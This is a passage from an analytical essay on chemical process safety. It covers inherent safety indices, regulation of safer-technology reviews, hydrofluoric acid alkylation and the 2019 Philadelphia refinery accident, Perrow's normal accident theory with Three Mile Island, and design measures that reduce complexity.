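The index barely reflects inventory, the property Kletz cared about most. Any amount from 0.1 to 250 tonnes scores one point, and every reactor in the methyl methacrylate comparison falls in that range. The index also counts only what is in the reactors, so a storage tank of MIC like the one at Bhopal would add nothing to the score. Even if someone counted the tank, 40 tonnes would score the same as one.

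Kidam and colleagues show the effect in a hydrogen peroxide plant, where a redesign replaced a 160-cubic-meter reactor with a 7-cubic-meter one. Both scored 8 on the prototype index. Heikkilä's index fell from 14 to 12, and the Dow Fire and Explosion Index, which companies have long used to rate more detailed designs, fell from 150 to 110. The smaller reactor used pure oxygen instead of air and sent a fast mixture of gas and liquid into the next vessel, where it could form an explosive mist. The designers changed that vessel to prevent the mist, and the Dow index dropped by 79 percent while the prototype index stayed the same.

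The Dow index needs details that don't exist early in design. Of the indices Kidam and colleagues compared, it agreed least with the experts on whole routes. They conclude that none of the indices works best at every stage.

Some of the scoring also ranks hazards in the wrong order. One of the experts pointed out that ammonia explodes at concentrations between 16 and 27 percent in air, a range of 11 points, while pentane explodes between 1.4 and 7.8 percent, a range of 6.4. The index therefore rates ammonia as the greater explosion hazard, though ammonia must reach more than ten times the concentration of pentane before it can ignite.

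The seven inputs leave out corrosion, side reactions, waste and the heat a reaction gives off. Heikkilä adds that the prototype index ignores equipment outside the reactors, which is usually most of the plant's equipment. Her own index includes several of the missing properties. But any single total depends on a judgment about how many points of toxicity equal a point of pressure, which the panel called the problem of apples and pears. A community downwind and a worker beside the reactor might reasonably choose different weights.

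These faults matter less if designers use the index as Lawrence intended, to narrow a list of routes before looking closely at a few. The difference between scores of 47 and 103 is probably meaningful, but the difference between 47 and 49 is not.

### How far the practice has spread

By most accounts, engineers accepted inherent safety quickly but applied it slowly. Kidam and colleagues report that a survey by Gupta and Edwards in 2002 found the principle well accepted in the industry but slow to be adopted. Edwards (2004), in *Are We Too Risk-Averse for Inherent Safety?*, wrote that it was becoming common knowledge but not yet common practice, though some inherently safer plants existed. *Encouraging the Use of Inherent Safety*, a later conference paper, says that companies miss most of the opportunities to make existing and modified plants inherently safer.

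Much of this testimony comes from people who want the practice to spread. It is also hard to check, because when designers leave a tank out of a plant, no record shows that they did. Kletz had someone search the literature for "inherently safer design" and got few references, mostly to his own papers. A search for "intensification", the term for making equipment smaller, mostly turned up work on images.

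Heikkilä cites a rise in U.S. accidents involving toxic chemicals, from an average of 6,900 a year in 1988–92 to 7,700 a year in 1993–95, as a sign that added protection is not enough. The rise could also come from more production or better reporting, and accident counts do not measure how many plants had tried inherently safer designs.

Practice changed fast in at least one case. Kletz writes that after Bhopal many companies drastically cut their stocks of MIC and other hazardous intermediates. They did so without an index or new laws requiring it. The change needed no new process route and often little new equipment, and every manager had seen the consequences of keeping large stocks.

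### Why it has been slow

The cost of existing plants explains much of the slow spread of inherently safer ones. Lawrence tested Kletz's claim that inherently safer plants are cheaper, using 1988 costs for Western European plants. On paper, the claim holds up well. The tertiary butyl alcohol route, which has the lowest index, costs 927 Deutschmarks per tonne of product to run, compared with 1,433 for the conventional route. Across the six routes, the index accounts for 90 percent of the variation in production cost when that cost includes a 20 percent return on investment. However, six routes is a small sample, and having more steps raises both the cost and the index.

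A company that already owns a conventional plant making 50,000 tonnes a year would save 506 marks a tonne, or about 25 million a year, by switching to tertiary butyl alcohol. The new plant would cost 178 million marks, so the return would be 14 percent. The best of the other four alternatives, ethylene via methyl propionate, gives 16 percent. A company that wants 20 percent will keep the old plant, even though it would never build one like it today. The calculation leaves out demolition and lost production, which would make switching look worse, and major repairs to the old plant, which would make switching look better.

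The way companies organize projects is another obstacle. Kletz's example is Higee, a distillation unit that spins, so it does the work of a tall column in a much smaller space. It holds far less liquid and can halve the cost of the distillation equipment. Few companies bought it, including the one that invented it. Managers doubted that rotating machinery would be reliable, though Higee turns no faster than an ordinary centrifuge. Distillation is a small part of the cost of a project, so a project manager who tried Higee would gain only a little if it worked and could miss the production target if it did not. A large company would probably gain a lot over many projects, but many had given up the central departments that could have paid for a trial.

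Heikkilä describes the same pressure from the side of designers, who work to tight schedules and habitually rely on standards and sound engineering practice. Standards favor old designs because they record what has already worked. Edwards blames a growing aversion to risking new ideas in a competitive business. These explanations fit the case of Higee, though one device is not enough to show how common the problem is.

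The lack of a way to measure inherent safety is a weaker explanation for the slow spread. Heikkilä reports that industry asked how to tell whether a design followed inherently safer principles, and she hoped a better index would help. Researchers have since produced at least half a dozen indices, but complaints about slow uptake have continued. The lack of a measure may still matter for the choice of equipment, where the indices are weakest.

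If Gupta and Edwards are right that the industry accepts the principle, unfamiliarity with it cannot be the main cause either. Unfamiliarity with particular devices such as Higee is more plausible. *Encouraging the Use of Inherent Safety* suggests that engineers lacked practical guidance on applying the principles at each stage, which would also be consistent with the industry accepting them.

Some engineers blame regulators for giving companies credit for added safety devices, though EPA's worst-case method gives no credit for equipment that someone or something has to switch on. But until recently, federal rules did not require companies to consider whether they needed the hazard at all.

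### Laws that require a look at alternatives

Contra Costa County, California, has many refineries and chemical plants close to homes. Its Industrial Safety Ordinance, in force since 1999, requires them to adopt inherently safer systems to the greatest extent feasible. New Jersey has required reviews of inherently safer technology at all plants under its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act since 2008. Companies there must look for safer options and explain why any they reject are infeasible, but the state does not choose for them.

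In 1996 EPA considered a federal requirement to search for safer alternatives and rejected it. Santo and colleagues, writing in CEP, quote its reasoning that hazard analysis teams already suggested such alternatives as opportunities arose. EPA did not believe that a compulsory search would add anything. The evidence on adoption gives some reason to doubt this. These teams normally study an existing plant or a nearly finished design, when only smaller changes are still possible.

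EPA required companies to assess safer technology in a 2017 rule, dropped the requirement in 2019, and restored it in 2024. The 2024 rule, signed on February 27, covers petroleum and chemical manufacturing processes in Program 3, the strictest of its three tiers. Companies must consider inherent measures first, then passive, active and procedural ones. In certain cases they must also put safeguards in place, though they can decline the inherently safer option. The analyses are due in 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well the rule works.

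EPA announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering the rule, and on February 24, 2026, it published a proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). According to the law firm Williams Mullen, the proposal would keep the analysis only for new Program 3 processes. After the comment period closed, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* predicted a final rule later in 2026. The 2024 requirement stands until EPA replaces it. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) notes that each rule so far has led to lawsuits, most still pending, and predicts that the next one will too.

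According to JD Supra's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements as Key Questions Remain*, EPA's main evidence is that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before the 2024 rule could have had any effect. This 45 percent drop suggests that the older requirements were reducing ordinary accidents. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of a rare, very large release, because a decade without a Bhopal would look the same in these figures whether or not that risk had fallen. Smaller inventories and different chemicals mainly prevent these very large releases.

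Limiting the analysis to new processes puts it where each review can change the most, but leaves out all the existing plants, where the hazards are now. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters* objects that the 2024 requirement already covered only a small group of highly hazardous facilities, and that EPA counted the burden on companies but ignored the benefits to communities and workers.

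### Hydrofluoric acid

The dispute over hydrofluoric acid (HF) in oil refining involves most of these issues. Refiners use it in alkylation, which joins small hydrocarbon molecules into a high-octane ingredient of gasoline. The acid is a catalyst, so a unit holds a lot of it but uses up little. It is very toxic and boils at about 20 °C, so a leak can form a cloud that drifts along the ground. Roughly a third of American refineries use it. Most of the others use sulfuric acid, which causes severe burns but hardly evaporates.

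On June 21, 2019, a pipe elbow ruptured in the HF alkylation unit at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery. The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2022 that the elbow, which dated from about 1973, contained more nickel and copper than the neighboring piping and had corroded faster. The refinery measured pipe thickness at selected points, which did not include this elbow. The escaping vapor, mostly propane, caught fire, and a vessel exploded. One fragment weighing about 38,000 pounds flew across the Schuylkill River.

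An operator in the control room opened a system that drained more than 300,000 pounds of HF from the unit into a separate drum within minutes, out of reach of the fire. Another active protection, water sprays meant to knock down any acid that escaped, did not start when needed. The fire and explosions cut off remote control of the pump, and a worker had to start it by hand about 40 minutes after the leak began. The Board estimated that at least 5,239 pounds of HF escaped from the equipment and that 3,271 pounds of it reached the air. Nobody died, but the refinery closed permanently.

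Refiners and their trade associations take accidents like this one as evidence that the protection works. About 1 percent of the acid got into the air during one of the worst refinery fires in years, and the industry's standard for HF units has become stricter over time. They also point out that sulfuric acid moves some of the risk elsewhere. A sulfuric acid unit uses up far more acid, most of which travels to another plant for regeneration and back. A refinery that converts has to replace or rebuild much of the unit, and some owners say they would close instead.

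Critics, including the union that represents many refinery workers, answer that the outcome depended on luck. The draining system had to survive the first minutes, the operator had to use it, and the fragments had to land where they did. Releasing even a tenth of the acid in a city could threaten a very large number of people. They add that sulfuric acid has been an alternative for decades and that there is now a newer one. Chevron's refinery in Salt Lake City has replaced HF with an ionic liquid, a salt that is liquid at low temperatures and gives off almost no vapor.

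The two sides disagree partly about which accidents to count. The industry's long record shows that its layers of protection usually hold, but not how often all of them would fail together, because that has not happened in an American city. The critics' strongest evidence is the pipe elbow, since inspectors were looking for corrosion but had not looked there. The elbow could still have started the same fire without HF, since propane was the main fuel, but there would have been no toxic cloud for the water sprays to stop. The critics have the better case if only the hazard is considered.

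The cost of using another catalyst depends on the age of the plant. A company designing a refinery today could choose one for little extra money. An existing refinery faces the same problem as the old methyl methacrylate plant, except that most of the benefit of converting goes to its neighbors and does not appear in its accounts. A company that weighs only its own return will therefore convert less often than the neighbors would want. This supports some kind of rule, though not necessarily a ban.

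The Chemical Safety Board recommended that EPA require refineries with HF alkylation units to analyze safer alternatives and assess whether they are practicable, but it did not ask for a ban. The 2024 rule required this analysis of every such refinery, regardless of its accident record. Under the 2026 proposal, refineries would no longer have to do the analysis for existing units.

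## Interactive complexity and tight coupling

The fire at the Philadelphia refinery cut off remote control of the water-spray pump, so one failure weakened the protection against another hazard. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, new edition 1999), Charles Perrow argued that some systems have so many hidden connections like this one, and leave people so little time to respond, that serious accidents will happen however well people run them.

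### Perrow's two properties

The first property, interactive complexity, depends on how parts affect each other. Perrow calls an interaction linear if it is part of the normal sequence of work, or if it is unplanned but people can see and understand it. On an assembly line, a stopped station holds up the next one, and everybody can see why. He calls an interaction complex if it is unfamiliar or unplanned, and operators either cannot see it or cannot quickly understand it. According to Ohio University's *Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's book, he thought that perhaps 90 percent of interactions are linear even in the systems most prone to such accidents, compared with 99 percent in simpler ones.

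Four design features make complex interactions more likely:

- **Shared components.** If one heat exchanger cools one process and warms another, its failure upsets both, and operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together.
- **Proximity.** Unrelated equipment that stands side by side can fail in the same fire.
- **Hidden feedback.** Many chemical plants use waste heat from a late step to warm an earlier one, so a disturbance can travel backward through the process.
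- **Indirect measurement.** Operators often cannot read the quantity they care about and have to infer it from another.

The second property, coupling, depends on how much slack there is between the parts. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot be delayed, the steps have a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and there are few spare supplies or people. Any backup has to be part of the design, whereas people can improvise one in a loosely coupled system. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (about 2001) gives a university as an example of loose coupling, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher, reverse a bad decision or let students take courses in a different order.

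Perrow drew the two properties as the axes of a chart and placed whole industries on it using his own judgment. Some of his placements are below.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, the post office | Universities, research firms |

When a dam fails, people can understand what is happening even if they cannot stop it. In a university, surprises are common, but there is usually time to deal with them. Only the systems in the top right corner combine surprises with a lack of time. Perrow expected these systems to have "system accidents", in which several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. He distinguished these from component failure accidents, in which one failure leads to another in an expected sequence. Component failure accidents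 are far more common everywhere, including in nuclear plants.

A system's position on the chart can also change. Perrow notes that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once rules on spacing and narrow routes kept planes apart.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory while advising the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In the reactor that failed, pumps circulated water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. This hot water passed through steam generators, where it boiled water in a second loop that drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, half full of water and half of steam, controlled the pressure in the first loop and cushioned it against shocks. No gauge measured the depth of water over the core, so operators relied on the level in the pressurizer.

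On March 28, 1979, four things went wrong within thirteen seconds, by Ohio University's account:

1. The pumps that fed the second loop stopped, probably because a leak of about a cupful of water triggered a false signal. The turbine shut down.
2. Emergency pumps started, but the valves in their pipes were still closed after maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that could have alerted the operators. They found the closed valves eight minutes later, although steam generators of this type can boil dry in two or three.
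3. With nothing carrying heat away, the pressure in the first loop rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The reactor shut down automatically, which stopped the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel went on giving off heat, as it does for days. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open.
4. A light on the control panel indicated that the relief valve had closed. In fact, the light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close.

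The operators could not see the next interaction. Water escaped through the open valve, and the pressure fell so far that the water in the core began to boil. The steam took up more space than the water had and pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the loop as a whole was losing water.

Emergency pumps were by then forcing cold water into the loop. The operators had learned in training not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its cushion of steam a shock could break the pipes. They saw the level rising and cut back the flow, which would have been right if the loop had held too much water. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons, a third of the coolant, until someone who had recently arrived worked out what was wrong. About half of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactive material escaped.

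Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) explains why the operators' other clues did not help. The relief valve had been leaking for weeks, so readings from its drain pipe were unreliable. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to switch some off. When hydrogen from the damaged fuel burned inside the containment building, the pressure jumped, but an operator testified that "we kind of wrote it off" as a possible instrument fault. This was not a foolish guess, because instruments were failing that day.

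### Perrow's argument and its consequences for policy

Perrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nothing is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings will all fail sometimes.
2. In an interactively complex system, some failures will combine in ways that nobody foresaw. Designers cannot guard against these combinations, and operators will not recognize them in time.
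3. In a tightly coupled system, the effects spread before anyone can work out what is happening or improvise a remedy.
4. Systems with both properties will therefore have some accidents that no amount of care can prevent.

He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. He also thought adding safeguards would not solve the problem, because they make the system more complex.

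Perrow's conclusion that system accidents are inevitable has little practical meaning without a rate, which his argument does not supply. A hundred plants running for thirty years accumulate 3,000 plant-years. If the chance of a system accident is one in a thousand per plant-year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If it is one in a million, the chance is about 0.3 percent. Accidents would be inevitable at either rate if the plants ran forever, but only the first rate is an urgent problem.

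The second premise also has a gap, because designers do not have to foresee a sequence of failures to protect people from its result. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of lifeboats, which help passengers no matter why the ship sinks.

Perrow's policy proposals rely heavily on the size of the possible harm. In *Normal Accidents* he recommended abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricting shipping and genetic engineering, and keeping but improving chemical plants and air travel. In the encyclopedia article he suggests making dangerous operations smaller, decoupling them, moving them away from cities, shutting some down, and making companies pay the full cost of their accidents. One of his examples is storing spent nuclear fuel in pools on top of reactors, which he says has no engineering justification.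 His 2007 book *The Next Catastrophe* went further and argued for shrinking concentrations of hazardous material, of people in dangerous places, and of economic power.

Perrow supports this approach by pointing to the role of luck in avoiding catastrophe. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None became a catastrophe, because other necessary conditions, such as an unwarned population living nearby, were missing. A smaller inventory or a greater distance removes one of those conditions, whatever caused the release. Perrow agrees with Kletz on this point, though he reached it from a theory about complexity.

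Perrow's case for abandoning nuclear power is weaker. He wrote in 1981 that reactors supplied about 12 percent of American electricity, and that idle non-nuclear plants kept for peak demand could supply more than twice as much. Many of those plants burned coal, oil or gas. Ohio University points out that Perrow deliberately left out the harm from fossil fuels because it comes from normal operation, not accidents. That is reasonable in a theory of accidents, but anyone deciding whether to replace one source of power with another has to count both kinds of harm.

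### How many accidents fit

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in 1999 that Perrow's theory applies to very few accidents. Perrow's own figures support the objection. American nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 reports of safety-related events a year. Perrow estimated that about 10 percent of these were accidents and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those were system accidents. That makes 15 to 30 system accidents a year, or at most 1 percent of the events. Perrow also conceded that Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each case.

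The concession about Bhopal and Chernobyl weakens the argument that a theory of rare accidents still matters because those accidents are the worst ones. It leaves Three Mile Island as the main example, and Hopkins later argued that even that accident was a management failure.

The history of the Three Mile Island accident supports his argument. In September 1977 the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water when the pressurizer level rose. The plant was running at only 9 percent capacity, and they found the valve before the core was damaged. Caryle Michelson, an engineer at another utility, described the whole sequence in a report that reached the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that November and the reactor's builder, Babcock & Wilcox, the following April. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox also wanted to warn every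 plant with similar equipment, but their memo was still awaiting a decision when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

Perrow reports all this but draws a different lesson. Utilities were sending the Commission about 2,000 reports a year, and he thinks people can tell which ones mattered only afterward. He adds that the warning could have helped the operators only if they had known what kind of leak they were facing. The instructions Babcock & Wilcox issued after the accident proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the company had to revise them.

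Hopkins has the better case on whether people could have foreseen the interaction, since several engineers had foreseen it. Perrow's evidence does show that a warning is hard to use if operators cannot see the state of the reactor. But a gauge for the water over the core would have made this interaction visible. One Babcock & Wilcox official was reluctant to add such a gauge because it might create other problems.

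### Organizations that seldom fail

Some researchers replied to Perrow by studying organizations that do dangerous work and seldom have disasters. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others looked at American air traffic control, two aircraft carriers, the management of power grids, and firefighting teams. They concluded that such organizations can avoid system accidents through technical skill, constant attention to small problems, learning from mistakes, and letting the people with the most relevant knowledge make decisions, whatever their rank.

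This also answers a dilemma Perrow raised. Tight coupling calls for central control, because there is no time to consult, but complexity calls for decisions by the operators closest to the problem. He doubted that one organization could do both. The high-reliability researchers thought the best ones did, for example by relying on a shared culture to keep people working toward the same goals when they act on their own.

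Dulac and colleagues dispute the evidence. Roberts proposed counting an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. They say it is hard to think of an unreliable organization by that standard, because most dangerous activities could go wrong every second. They would compare accident rates instead, and they note that the rate for landing on aircraft carriers is fairly high.

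They also argue that the organizations in these studies were neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them, and it keeps planes far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can delay or divert its planes. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that such organizations had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". The Space Shuttle, by contrast, had just over 4,000 components in the most critical category, and NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force that allowed it to fly with known problems unresolved.

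If Dulac and colleagues are right, the safety record of these organizations is evidence for loose coupling and does not refute Perrow. But if his supporters reclassify every safe system as loosely coupled, no safe system can count against the theory. Perrow saw the problem. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), quote a footnote in which he admits that he may have judged how complex some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had accidents.

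The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using near misses in the American nuclear weapons program and concluded that Perrow's explained them better. Leveson and colleagues reply that the same record could show either that the United States was lucky or that its defenses were robust. It is hard to choose between these readings without a measure of complexity that is independent of accidents.

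### Complexity as a choice

Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling increase risk, but they reject the claim that accidents are normal in particular industries. They argue this partly by comparing Perrow's chart with accident records. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airlines crash very seldom, although Perrow placed both among the complex, tightly coupled systems, while mines, refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. The comparison is weakened because Perrow also placed chemical plants in that group and expected mines to have many component failure accidents. The low rates for weapons and airliners are harder for him to explain, although he predicted only that system accidents would happen, not that they would be common.

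They argue more convincingly that Perrow should have classified designs instead of industries. Nuclear reactions have fixed physical properties, but reactors differ in how closely their parts depend on each other and how fast trouble spreads. Perrow mostly knew American reactors, which had long followed one basic design. He acknowledged that Canadian reactors were reportedly more forgiving, though less efficient, and that American utilities had scaled up a design made for submarines.

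Leveson and colleagues add that Perrow treated redundancy (duplicate parts and backup systems) as the only way to make a system safer. They agree that redundancy adds complexity and can encourage people to take risks. But engineers can also remove the hazard, separate the parts, or leave out what the system does not need, and these changes often make the system simpler. Dulac and colleagues say that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but they do not give figures for how often or at what cost. Designers sometimes accept complexity to save money, as in Perrow's chemical plant, where reusing waste heat is more complex than burning extra fuel but less expensive.

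The chart also lacks an axis for the hazard. A bakery may transform its materials in complicated ways, but it cannot poison a city. Perrow acknowledged that universities are complex without being dangerous, and he considered the potential for catastrophe separately. Leveson and colleagues think the missing axis makes comparisons between industries meaningless, because the likelihood of an accident cannot be compared without specifying the kind of accident.

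Their last objection is that both sides in the debate confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers intended, but a system of reliable parts can still be dangerous. Perrow's definition of a system accident requires failures, so it excludes cases like the explosion at Moerdijk, where the protective devices worked as designed and trapped the gas. This criticism of the definition is fair, but it arguably strengthens Perrow's broader claim, because unforeseen interactions can occur even when nothing breaks.

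### Accidents from reasonable but false beliefs

The sociologist John Downer describes another kind of unavoidable accident, which can happen without complexity or tight coupling. He calls an accident "epistemic" if it happens because engineers held a belief that was well founded at the time but turned out to be false.

His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In April 1988 a Boeing 737 lost about 18 feet of its cabin roof over Hawaii, and the rush of air swept a flight attendant to her death. The pilots landed the plane, and everyone else survived. Engineers had believed that a crack in the aircraft's skin would stop at the next reinforcing strip and let the air out gradually, and tests had supported them. But after nearly 90,000 flights, this plane had many tiny cracks along a row of rivets, a condition the tests had not reproduced, and the cracks joined into one long tear.

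Downer argues that no amount of testing can rule out such accidents, because engineers choose which conditions to reproduce using the same theories that the test is supposed to check. The American investigators put more weight on the airline, whose inspectors had missed the damage. Both explanations can be true, since better inspection could have saved this plane without correcting the mistaken belief.

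Simplifying a system does not prevent epistemic accidents, because even a single part can behave in a way nobody expected. Experience with a design helps more than simplifying it. Downer expects these accidents to be more common in new designs, and expects engineers to learn more from them than from the chance combinations of failures that Perrow describes.

### Attempts to measure complexity

Sammarco reports in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005) that Hopkins also complained of "ill-defined concepts" and the lack of any criteria for measuring complexity and coupling. Frederick Wolf tried to supply a measure for oil refineries in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). He treated a refinery as a set of process units, the pipes that link them, and the nodes where pipes and units meet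 and where operators monitor flow, pressure and temperature. From these he calculated the maximum number of states the refinery could be in.

The number of possible states grows very fast with the number of nodes. A hypothetical plant with ten nodes, each of which can read low, normal or high, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible states. An eleventh node triples this to 177,147.

Wolf found that complex, tightly coupled refineries had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions. *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002), a related study of 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997, found a link between the resources available to a refinery and its accidental releases (p = 0.01). *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which uses a sample of the same size from the same years, reports the link after controlling for complexity and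 coupling. Wolf suggests that tight coupling may come partly from budget decisions and not only from the chemistry of the process.

These results fit Perrow's theory, but they are not a strong test of it. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if chance were the only cause; it does not show how many releases a simpler refinery would avoid. A refinery with more units and pipes has more places to leak, so it would have more ordinary component failures even if Perrow were wrong about unforeseen interactions. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to sort the releases into system accidents and component failures.

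Sammarco tested an earlier step in the argument, the claim that complexity makes a system harder to understand. He had 32 people operate a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting control system, and measured the complexity of each by the connections between its inputs and outputs. Participants rated the complex version as less predictable and harder to observe and use. Five of his fifteen measures of complexity were related to these ratings. The experiment supports Perrow's account of what operators experience, although no participant had to deal with an emergency.

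Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues (2007) did a much larger study, *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*, using the accident histories that companies must file with EPA. Of the 15,145 American facilities they analyzed, 1,173 (7.7 percent) had reported at least one accident in the previous five years. Their main measure is total hazard, which is different from Perrow's complexity. For each listed chemical, they divide the largest quantity on site by the threshold at which EPA requires a filing, take the base-2 logarithm, and add up the results. The threshold for chlorine is 2,500 pounds, so a site with 10,000 pounds scores log₂ 4 = 2. Doubling the chlorine adds one point, and so does adding a second chemical at twice its threshold.

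| Total hazard score | Facilities with an accident in five years |
|---|---|
| Under 5 | Under 4 percent |
| 50–150 | About 40 percent |
| 300–400 | Approaching 100 percent |

This is a very large effect, but it has several possible explanations. Sites with many hazardous chemicals tend to be bigger, and the share of sites with an accident rises with the number of employees, from under 3 percent at sites with fewer than ten to nearly 30 percent at sites with 1,000. Sites with many hazardous chemicals probably have more complicated processes too, so the score may partly reflect complexity. Facilities covered by the federal process safety standard had a much higher risk of accidents, and size and total hazard explained only about half of the difference. Complexity might account for some of the rest, but regulators may also have chosen to cover the processes that were already the most dangerous.

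The same records partly support the high-reliability researchers. Among 10,446 facilities that filed in both 1999–2000 and 2004–2005, total hazard rose but the accident rate fell significantly. Kleindorfer and colleagues think that the regulation may have helped, although changes in reporting could also explain some of the drop. The number of accidents that affected people or property outside the plant did not fall.

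Good everyday safety does not seem to protect a plant from major accidents. *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) matched 1,086 facilities to their records of ordinary workplace injuries and illnesses. Those that had suffered a major accident, such as one that caused a death, an evacuation or at least $100,000 of damage, had an everyday injury rate 24 percent lower than the others. The type of industry can explain this difference. Poultry processors, for example, have many injuries but few hazardous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have the opposite pattern. After Elliott and colleagues adjusted for total hazard, they found no statistically significant link in either direction. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, and an independent panel concluded that the company had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence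 that its processes were safe.

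## Simplicity and slack, and where they conflict with small inventories

Nobody has a good measure of complexity or coupling, but designers know many ways to reduce both. They can leave parts out, make equipment that people cannot easily assemble or operate wrongly, keep systems apart, and add slack so that a disturbance takes longer to spread. Leaving parts out usually shrinks the inventory too, because there are fewer vessels to hold material. Slack is harder to reconcile with a small inventory, because it often consists of a large tank of the hazardous material.

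### Fewer parts, and parts that fit only one way

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling them. Vapor leaves at the top, and some of it has to return as liquid and trickle down the column for the separation to be good. In the usual layout, a long pipe carries the vapor down to a condenser, the liquid collects in a drum, and a pump lifts part of it back up. Kletz suggested condensing the vapor at the top instead, either inside the column or in an air cooler mounted on it, so that the liquid returns by gravity.

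| Part that disappears | Failures that disappear with it |
|---|---|
| Long vapor pipe | Leaks at its joints, corrosion |
| Drum | Overfilling, running empty, a leak of everything it holds |
| Pump and its spare | Leaking seals, motor failure, starting against a closed valve |
| Level gauge and control valve on the drum | False readings, a stuck valve |

In the new layout, a leaking tube is harder to reach at the top of a tall column, and the fans of an air cooler still need power. The layout also loses the drum's reserve of liquid, which kept the column steady when something upstream faltered.

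Kletz favors removing equipment because every extra item can fail or corrode, gives people another chance to make a mistake, and must be built and maintained, which is when many accidents happen. ExxonMobil engineers Kelly Keim and Scott Ostrowski describe a larger example in Chemical Processing's *Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety* (2015). Designers of a sulfonic acid plant eliminated a compressor and two drums, which greatly reduced the amount of toxic sulfur dioxide in the process, but the plant then needed a refrigerant that damages the ozone layer, where the older design used cooling water.

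Designers can also make mistakes physically difficult. William Levinson, writing in CEP (2014), calls this "can't rather than don't", a phrase from the Ford Motor Company. Early punch presses crushed thousands of workers' hands despite warning signs, so Ford built presses that ran only when the worker pushed two buttons, one with each hand. Levinson proposes testing a design by asking why a given accident cannot happen. For example, oxygen cannot enter a pipe for flammable gas if the threads of the connectors do not match, and no further explanation is needed. If the explanation takes several rounds of "why", the safety system is probably complex. A short answer can still be incomplete. Two buttons protect only the worker who pushes them, so a press for two workers needs four.

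Keim and Ostrowski describe a fix that cost almost nothing. Before repairing a large pump, workers had to lock its electrical switch so that nobody could turn the power back on, but they kept hanging the lock on the handle of the cabinet door, where it did no good. Training, a sign on the cabinet and a second sign at the handle did not solve the problem, but sawing the lock's attachment point off the handle did.

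People can defeat such measures if they have a reason to. At another plant, operators used nitrogen at 140 psi to clear a pipe that often clogged with aluminum chloride. If one valve had been open or leaking, the gas could have burst a safety disk and blown the corrosive powder over several acres. The plant lowered the pressure of the nearest supply to 75 psi, which made the dangerous method harder but did not stop the pipe from clogging. After hours of failing to clear a clog, one operator joined two hoses to reach the higher-pressure supply.

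### Strength, separation and time

A vessel that could build up pressure normally has a relief valve, and often a scrubber or flare to treat what the valve releases. A vessel strong enough to hold the highest pressure its contents could produce needs none of these. Etchells (2004), in *Process Intensification*, a paper from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, points out that this is easier with a small vessel. For a given pressure, the wall thickness must be proportional to the radius. A vessel with a twentieth of the volume and the same shape has a radius 2.7 times smaller, so its wall can be 2.7 times thinner. Similarly, Edwards recommends building vessels to withstand a full vacuum, so that they cannot collapse.

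Hendershot (CEP, 2012) asks whether a vessel strong enough to contain a runaway reaction is inherent or passive safety, and answers that the classification does not matter as long as the design is suitable. The designers must still calculate the highest pressure correctly. At Moerdijk, the designers did not believe that the reaction that destroyed the reactor could occur. A vessel without a relief valve would have no backup protection if its designers made a similar mistake.

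The height of a pipe can sometimes replace instruments. At the plant with the aluminum chloride, a silo held up to 80,000 pounds of the powder, which reacts violently with water and gives off toxic hydrogen chloride. A nearby scrubber used water to wash dust out of the silo's exhaust gas. If the scrubber's drain clogged, the water could back up into the silo. The engineers made the water enter the scrubber through an open funnel whose rim was well below the top of the silo, where the usual solution would have been level sensors, alarms and an automatic cut-off. If the drain clogs, the water spills out of the funnel before it can reach the powder.

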